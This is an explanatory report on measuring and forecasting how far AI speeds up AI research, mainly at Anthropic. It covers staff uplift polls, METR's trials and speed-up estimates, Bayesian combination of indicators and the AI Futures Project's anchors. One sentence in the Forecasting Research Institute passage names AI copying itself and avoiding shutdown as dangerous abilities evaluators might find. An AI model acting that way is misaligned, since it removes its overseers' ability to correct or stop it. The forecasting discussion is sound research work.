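In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the multiple was only about 1.55.

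Part of this difference comes from measuring different things. Greenblatt's figure is for "serial labour acceleration". This is the factor X at which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and giving it all up to have its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, X times as fast. The poll question was about something closer to how much longer people would need to produce their current output without AI.

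When AI makes some work so cheap that people do much more of it, the value of that work can differ greatly from the value of the human time it would have taken. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on this, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

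A researcher with a 40-hour week might spend 20 hours reading, planning and talking to colleagues, and 20 hours directing agents, which produce what would have taken her 140 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would take her 160 hours, so she reports a fourfold gain. But suppose only 42 of the 140 hours' worth of agent work mattered, and the rest went into plots and tools that made no difference. The useful work would then take her 62 hours without AI (20 + 42), which is 1.55 times her 40-hour week.

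Anthropic tried to limit this effect by asking only about projects that people would have worked on regardless. But researchers can still add low-effort extras to those projects. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold.

Greenblatt separates two further quantities that people call uplift. The first, "parallel labour acceleration", is the gain from having X times as many staff, which is worth less than having the same staff work X times as fast (serial acceleration). The second is the share of work done by AI, which is worth less still when converted to the same multiple. If AI did 90% of the work, leaving people a tenth of it, Greenblatt thinks the gain could be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration. A forecaster therefore can't plot all these numbers on one graph.

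### From uplift to pace

Greenblatt's post also gives a rough way to convert uplift into the speed of AI progress. He assumes that about two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from using more computing power to train models. If researchers work L times as fast and have C times as much computing power for experiments, the overall speed-up is about

(2/3) × L^0.55 × C^0.45 + 1/3.

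With C fixed at 1, only the labour term changes.

| Serial labour acceleration | Speed-up in AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.9 |

Even a true fourfold gain would less than double the pace, because the experiments also need computing power. But the exponents behind this estimate are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, so a fourfold gain could multiply the pace by anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1.

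Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If that means serial acceleration, the required factor is about 40. Greenblatt thinks about 5 would be enough, and by his account the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8. People who agreed about uplift could therefore still disagree about whether the company was close to a dangerous threshold.

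Greenblatt's forecast depends heavily on uplift. If he believed there was a fourfold serial acceleration, his median for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3. Most of that shift would come from concluding that AI was already more capable than he had realised, and less of it from expecting faster progress afterwards.

Greenblatt's formula can also be used to convert an overall rate of progress into a serial acceleration. The AI Futures Project later calculated from METR's findings that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, this corresponds to a serial acceleration of about 3.7 by October 2026. Staff were then reporting a gain of around 12 times, roughly three times that figure. In March, the poll result was 2.6 times Greenblatt's estimate. Staff may therefore overstate the gain by a fairly steady factor, though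 both comparisons rely on uncertain estimates.

Records of code output don't settle how much more productive researchers have become. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code without accounting for quality. Kwa considers what the figure implies about researchers' productivity, in a post whose conclusions others at METR dispute. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each line still needs as much planning and discussion as before, even instant coding would only double output. For output to rise eightfold, everything except coding must have taken at most an eighth of the engineer's time. That seems unlikely, so engineers probably now put much less thought into each line. This could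 mean that planning is less of a bottleneck than it looked, or that much of the new code matters little.

### Can people judge their own uplift?

METR's 2025 randomised trial gives the best-known reason to doubt staff polls. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took about 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

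The slowdown finding is now out of date because it comes from early 2025 tools. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left AI less room to help. In February 2026, METR reported on newer data and said it believes developers gain more from current tools than they did in early 2025. But by then many developers didn't want to do some of their tasks without AI. If they keep those tasks out of the experiment, the trial misses the work where AI helps most and underestimates the gain. This bias is likely to get worse as the tools improve, so randomised trials may become harder to run as their results become more important.

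The gap between how fast developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is more relevant today than the slowdown itself. A person who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. That remains true with better models, although a very large speedup would be harder to mistake for a slowdown.

METR raised similar doubts about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR said the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing, and how finely the questions distinguished between answers, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought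 the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Later staff polls gave much higher figures. The Indian Express notes that the gain of around 12 times staff reported in October was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If staff exaggerate by a constant factor, the doubling is real even though the level is wrong. But these were informal Slack polls about different models, and staff may exaggerate more when a new model impresses them.

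Greenblatt would rather survey employees who have thought hard about the definitions than a representative sample. That would reduce misunderstandings, but people who think a lot about AI forecasting may also have strong views about the answer. He also suggests that an outside group run the interviews at several companies, which would make the companies' figures comparable.

### Finished research

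Judging the research itself avoids some of these problems, because experts can examine a result without knowing how long it took. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project, run from start to finish by its agents, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from 0%, if the strong model did no better than weak supervision would allow, to 100%, if it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in around a week. The agents reached 97% with a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power.

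The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week, so the comparison doesn't establish that they were better per hour. Still, the result shows that agents can make progress on an open problem when they can check their own score.

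In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less defined goal. The agents worked on research questions from two unpublished conference papers, so they couldn't have learned the answers during training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the papers, with a model from another company, had a similar result.

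Two cases are a small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach, though they also know better than anyone what a good answer would involve. A likely reason the results differ from those of Anthropic's project is that Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, while these agents had to judge for themselves whether their work answered the question.

Automated research looks better when judged by peer review, since at least one automated paper has passed review at a workshop. But a reviewer decides whether a finished paper meets a venue's standard, often after only a few hours with it, while an original author can notice that the agents missed the point of the question.

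Anthropic has also tested models' judgement on smaller decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave models the work up to that point, and prompted them to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with the human's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

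The test deliberately used 129 cases in which the researchers had chosen poorly. In 127 other cases, where the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. An equal mix of the two would give a win rate of about 42%, though nobody knows how often each kind occurs in ordinary research. The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful than either level. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. These are early signs that AI can help to choose ideas, but working from ready-made situations or options, as in both tests, is easier than setting a research direction.

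By contrast, progress on a fixed goal has been very fast. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program without changing its results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the latest result doesn't mean the company can train its real models 52 times as fast.

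### Pace at Anthropic

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold Anthropic has set for dramatic acceleration as making two years of progress in one. Before reaching that threshold, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI was leading 26% of its research and that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

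The two findings are compatible, since extent can rise a long way before pace does. But Anthropic seems to have been less certain in private. Brinsa reports that the private version of the company's August risk report gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

Published estimates of the speed-up have since varied. thezvi gives the figure from the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5. Infobae reports the figure for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Lorica describes how METR's estimate changed with its method.

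| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, November 2026, including unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, range across methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4 |

All of METR's figures in the table use benchmark scores, so they share benchmarks' weaknesses. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and could overstate improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

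The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 matters especially to forecasters interested in AI progress in general. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The first would mean 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, and the second would make the comparison across companies less reliable.

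Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold also depends on what counts towards it. If AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone contributes the factor of about 1.7 mentioned above. At 2.8, the top of METR's 95% interval, the same calculation gives 2.4. So Anthropic's September statement could be true, but METR's results can't confirm it. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

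Few people can check the 80% figure. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Toner and colleagues had already warned that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that details about the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report within weeks with the company's own analysis (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

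### Could the effects be late?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam asked why there was so little sign of one. He read models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. He also argued that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors. That fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the wider group of companies, though 1.4 would still be an acceleration.

One reply is that AI's help with research affects finished models only after a delay. A model finished in August reflects research from many earlier months. If the share of AI-led work at Anthropic rose steadily from about zero in February to 26% in August, it averaged about 13% over that period. The August model would mostly reflect research done with a share of 13% or less, and the effect of the 26% share would appear in later models.

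In assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that even if AI caused the faster progress behind the model, earlier models were responsible, not Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thinks the opposite conclusion follows, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

METR's newer data gives the lag argument some support. METR's figure of 1.9 includes newer, unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, and it is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card. But METR's interval is so wide that the difference of 0.2 could easily be noise.

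The timing of the acceleration also counts against the lag argument. Benchmark progress sped up from October 2025. AI was still leading less than 1% of the work in February, and presumably was in October too, so work at level 4 can't explain the start of the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI at lower levels of the scale could also have contributed by speeding up people who still made all the decisions. If so, the share of work that AI leads is a poor early indicator of pace, and a forecaster waiting for it to rise would have noticed the acceleration too late.

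Anyone who relies on a lag should say how long it is, because an unspecified lag can excuse any flat result. If the lag is about six months, models that Anthropic finishes in early 2027 should improve noticeably faster than those from mid-2026. If they don't, that would count in Naam's favour, unless computing power had become scarcer or Anthropic had deliberately slowed down.

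## How should readings of indicators and direct forecasts be combined?

A forecaster who already has a direct forecast and then sees a new reading of an indicator has to decide how far to move. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | outcome is coming) / P(reading | outcome isn't coming).

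Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will do nearly all the research at some company by the end of 2028, so her odds are 1 to 4. METR then publishes an unusually long time horizon. If she thinks that reading is 1.5 times as likely if automation will arrive by then as if it won't, her odds rise to 1.5 to 4, which is a 27% chance. If she thinks it is six times as likely, they rise to 6 to 4, or 60%.

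A forecaster can't determine the likelihood ratio from METR's data alone. The ratio expresses how strongly the indicator is linked to the outcome, and she has to estimate it by asking how often she would see such a reading if research depended mostly on skills that METR doesn't test.

### Signals that everyone expects

A signal carries little information if it was likely whether or not automation is coming. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of automation at 20%, and expects a reading with 90% probability if automation is coming and 80% if it isn't. Seeing the reading would raise her forecast only to 22%, while not seeing it would lower her forecast to 11%. The 2025 RE-Bench result was a signal of this kind for many people. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey was "basically right" about the score, as Epoch AI put it, so the result gave that person little reason to change other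 forecasts.

The likelihood ratio also leaves out how often a signal appears, which matters when a forecaster is choosing what to watch. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use a measure called the value of information, which allows for both:

value = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀), where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when the chance is 50%. The forecast starts at p and becomes p₁ if the signal appears, which has probability q, or p₀ if it doesn't. The table applies the formula to four invented signals, each starting from a forecast of 20%.

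| Signal | Chance if outcome is coming | Chance if it isn't | Forecast if signal appears | Forecast if it doesn't | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected either way | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% | 0.009 |
| Weak but common | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% | 0.019 |
| Strong but rare | 6% | 1% | 60% | 19% | 0.011 |
| Strong and common | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0.153 |

The rare signal would triple the forecast, but it appears only 2% of the time, so the weak, common signal is more useful on average.

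### METR's pilot survey

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. It asked how they would react to particular signals about AI research. The main question was whether automating AI research would make AI progress at least three times as fast.

To pose it, they needed a unit of progress and chose effective compute. Earlier sections treated this as computing power multiplied by software efficiency, but METR's definition is more exact. The increase in effective compute between an old model and a newer, better one is the factor by which developers would have had to scale up computing power to match the new model with the algorithms of the old one's time, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the new model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much as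 the old ones for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

"The same performance" is hard to measure. Researchers had often measured it by how well a model predicts text, which misses improvements from later stages of training. METR and the institute instead asked participants to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. That is closer to what people care about, but nobody can look up the verdict of an imaginary panel.

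The question was then whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a demanding test because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year (an invented figure), it would have grown a millionfold in six years. Matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

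| Supposition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above human level on RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

The percentages are medians. Both groups thought rapid acceleration was most likely to come from better post-training (the stages after a model's first, largest phase of training) and that a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely.

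RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected models to saturate it by 2027. One also doubted that it captured novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed important for speeding up research a lot. The month-long projects were a better signal, at least for the superforecasters, whose move from 8% to 18% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' ratio was 1.03, which, taken literally, means they regarded AI outperforming researchers on month-long projects as almost no evidence of a coming acceleration.

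That is hard to believe, and there are several possible explanations. The experts may have already been nearly sure that AI would pass the test, so assuming it would have given them no new information. The deadline may also have lowered their answers, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027. The figure could also be an accident of the sample, since the median of eight answers is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth when ranked, and one or two people could have moved it several points.

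METR calls the results only suggestive, and the sample doesn't support a stronger claim. Of the eight experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had research experience in machine learning. METR says they don't represent AI experts in general. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and their written reasons showed that some had understood the concepts differently. The direction of the superforecasters' change seems believable, but a forecaster shouldn't use 2.5 as a measured likelihood ratio.

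### Sets of linked questions

A single signal is rarely conclusive, so forecasters have looked for ways to use many. Philip Tetlock's question clusters are sets of narrow questions that organisers can score and that together inform a broad question they can't score. Clusters ease the trade-off he describes between rigour and relevance, provided someone picks the right narrow questions.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) tested a way of picking indicators. Its broad question, called the "ultimate question", was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The method would work the same way for automated AI research.

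1. **Interview people.** They asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for their own forecast, and then for events that would change it a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree.
2. **Write questions.** The interviews produced 75 questions with precise resolution criteria.
3. **Collect conditional forecasts.** Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it happened or didn't.
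4. **Rank the questions.** They ranked them by value of information.

They then compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

Even the good questions were not very informative. McCaslin and colleagues express each score as a percentage of the maximum possible value. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the authorities responding badly, scored 6.3%. One about revenue from deep learning scored 1.7%. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%, and one about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. The ranking is rough because the figures come from eight people making quick judgements about very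 small probabilities, but it suggests that popular forecasting questions are often poor guides to other outcomes.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has since opened a version to the public. It has the ultimate question, four indicator questions, and four conditional pairs. For each pair, forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if an indicator question resolves yes and the chance if it resolves no.

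The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving eight models 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. For each question, a model had to propose a smaller one that would resolve within a 30-day window. The score depended on how much the market price of the main question changed when the smaller one resolved. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that relied on random timing, and the weaker models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from it, so for now people probably still have to choose the indicators.

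For automated AI research, the candidate indicators are mostly the measurements in the previous section. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends setting triggers in advance for revising the assumptions behind longer timelines, which makes it harder to explain a reading away. Its triggers include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. The second trigger needs a definition of "substantially". Anthropic's index put 26% of its research at the level where AI leads and over 90% at or above the level where AI collaborates, so the company could be only halfway to the trigger or far past it, depending on whether collaboration counts.

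Forecasters also need to know how the questions in a set are related. Starting from 20%, two signals that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 raise the forecast to 69% if they are independent given the outcome. If the second only repeats the first, the forecast should rise only to 43%. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how strongly the questions in a related study of AI risk are correlated, so it can't say what people should believe in 2030 when several resolve together.

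### Can new data settle the disagreement?

Toner and colleagues reported on a workshop, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that reached a discouraging conclusion about all such signals. Participants kept talking past one another because they had different models of how AI research works.

| Model | How automation proceeds |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next |
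| Fizzle | AI does a growing share, but the improvements are too small to compound and progress levels off |
| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some activities, and the others limit the pace |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do |

A rise in AI's share of the work from 26% to 50% would fit all four, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them would be close to 1. Each side can also explain contrary evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took it as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software tools around the models. When AI takes over more tasks, people who expect fast progress think those tasks will help automate the rest. People who expect slow progress reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest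 to specify and check, so rapid progress now only means that it will stall sooner.

METR's pilot seems to contradict this conclusion. When the two groups supposed that AI beats people at month-long projects, the gap between their medians fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that observing such a result would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

But that is only what happens if AI passes the test. Suppose both groups gave it a 30% chance of passing. For their answers to be consistent, the experts would then have to say about 19.8% if it fails and the superforecasters 3.7%, a gap of 16 points. The average gap, weighted by the chance of each result, would still be 12. A question can bring two groups closer on average only if they disagree about its answer. If the experts gave AI an 80% chance of passing and the superforecasters gave it 10%, the gap would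 narrow to 2.5 points after a pass and 11 after a failure. (All of this treats a group's medians as if one person had given them.)

The pilot also asked about effects on society, such as global energy use halving or doubling in a year. For all four extreme events, the experts' median forecasts were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when asked to suppose a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained, even with a tenfold one. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, which they expected to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether that acceleration implied AGI, and they pointed to physical obstacles and human intervention.

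An earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute supports the same conclusion. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics for eight weeks, and asked them to find questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong candidate, although people often discuss it as if it would decide the matter.

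These studies support a narrower version of the workshop's finding. Indicators may settle disagreements about the direct effects of what they measure, such as whether research speeds up once AI can do long research projects. They help much less with disagreements about distant effects, where each further step depends on assumptions that the indicators don't test.

People may also revise their forecasts less after seeing an indicator than they predicted they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasters who predicted the result of a biology trial and made forecasts again after learning it. Their median forecast for performance with help from AI was 27%, and the result was 5%. Most of them then lowered their forecasts of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly. That may have been reasonable, because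 outbreaks depend on much besides laboratory skill, but a large surprise about an indicator doesn't always lead to a large change in the forecast of the outcome.

Some signals would distinguish between the workshop's four models. If AI keeps taking over tasks while researchers move to new kinds of work, that favours the expanding pie model. Toner and colleagues also suggest measuring how fast AI progresses from engineering to experiments, then ideas, then strategy. Steady progress would be evidence against a permanent bottleneck, although data about the later stages may arrive only shortly before full automation.

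### Averaging two forecasts

Often a forecaster has two finished forecasts instead of one forecast and a new reading. Suppose a direct forecast gives January 2031 with a typical error of 24 months, and a proxy forecast gives January 2029 with a typical error of 18. If neither is biased, the best weighted average gives the direct forecast a weight of

w = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the typical errors of the direct and proxy forecasts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The average then has a typical error of

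√(s₁²s₂²(1 − ρ²)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)).

| Correlation of errors | Weight on direct forecast | Combined date | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | September 2029 | 14.4 months |
| 0.5 | 23% | June 2029 | 17.3 months |
| 0.75 | 0% | January 2029 | 18 months |

If the two forecasts' errors are independent, adding the less accurate forecast reduces the typical error by a fifth. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding it hardly helps, and at 0.75 it doesn't help at all.

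Misjudging the correlation makes the combined date only slightly less accurate, but it distorts the stated confidence much more. A forecaster who assumes independence when the true correlation is 0.5 will choose a weight of 36% and report an error of 14.4 months. The actual error of that average is 17.5 months, which is only slightly larger than the minimum possible.

Direct and proxy forecasts of automated research are probably far from independent, because most people who give a direct forecast have seen METR's graph. We can avoid counting the graph twice by starting from a dated direct forecast and revising it only for readings published afterwards. Another option is to ask people what they would forecast without having seen the graph, though few could answer reliably.

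A weighted average also assumes that both forecasts are imperfect measurements of the same date. If they come from rival theories, one of which is badly wrong, the average can be a date that neither theory predicts, such as 2034 for forecasts of 2028 and 2040. A mixture is safer in that case because it gives each forecast's whole range of dates a share of the probability. But with equal weights, a mixture of the two forecasts in the example has a typical error of 24 months, compared with 14.4 months for the weighted average.

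### Indicators that share their evidence

The same arithmetic applies to groups of indicators. If n forecasts each have a typical error of s, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average has a typical error of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Number of forecasts, each off by 18 months | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4 months | 14.7 months | 16.8 months |
| 10 | 5.7 months | 13.3 months | 16.3 months |
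| No limit | 0 | 12.7 months | 16.1 months |

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 between them give little more information than one. Forecasts based on AI indicators could easily be that correlated. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores, METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic also rely on benchmark scores, and some forecasters calculate time horizons from the index. If companies get better at checkable programming tasks without getting better at choosing experiments, all these measures will rise together and mislead forecasters in the same direction.

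A less precise indicator can improve a combined forecast more than another precise benchmark would, if its errors have different causes from those of the benchmarks already included. Benchmarks are biased towards work that can be checked. A panel of authors judging finished research wouldn't share that bias, nor would a record of how often people overrule an agent's choice of experiment.

### AI Futures' three anchors

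The August 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project combines three indicators, called "anchors": the time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue. Each anchor gives its own range of dates for an automated coder. The group combines these ranges in a mixture, and each forecaster chooses their own weights.

Uplift gets the most weight. The simple version assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

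| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 months |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 months |

The choice of threshold matters much less for uplift than for time horizons, where moving it from a working month to a working year added 14 months to the forecast. That is the group's main reason for preferring uplift. But the main uncertainty is now the current level of uplift, which nobody has measured well. The average answer in Anthropic's staff survey was 4, while Kokotajlo's lower bound is roughly 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards.

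The doubling time has the same weakness. In Anthropic's surveys, estimated coding uplift was 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, so the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled 3.6 times. But the two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. If the second should have been 2, the gain doubled only twice. METR (2026) regards surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is longer than the surveys imply, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

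A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised a different objection, that making programmers faster by any factor isn't evidence that AI can work without them. Another reader replied that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift should show how much is left. That inference holds if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones, but the workshop participants couldn't agree on whether they do.

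The revenue anchor relates the leading company's annualised revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise. The AI Futures Project then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. Revenue is measured from sales instead of tests, so its errors should partly differ from those of test scores. The sales figures will be audited once the companies publish accounts. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The group had warned in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that revenue trends change all the time and that the right revenue threshold is unclear.

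All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently", since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. That rules out deliberate tuning, but all three anchors use the same model of effective compute, with the same assumptions about future computing power. The revenue curve also uses the capabilities index directly, and the group used an index of Anthropic's models to correct the doubling time for uplift. The same people chose the inputs for every anchor. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

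A mixture doesn't get narrower when the anchors agree, so forecasters have to judge for themselves whether agreement justifies more confidence. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident and moved his date one month earlier, citing a fourth method that compared real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. By this method, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, or in early 2028 if it continued at 60%. The comparison uses some of the same measures as the other methods, including uplift, so a small adjustment was about right.

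His colleagues instead adjusted their forecasts toward later dates. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, replacing its median of December 2028 with 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. In effect, both averaged the model with their own direct forecasts, with most of the weight on the model.

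These forecasts can't be averaged directly with most surveys, because since August the group has assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A direct forecast normally accounts for the chance that governments or companies will slow it down. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by some date at full speed, and a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would cut that 50% to 20%. The figure to compare with a survey is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%.
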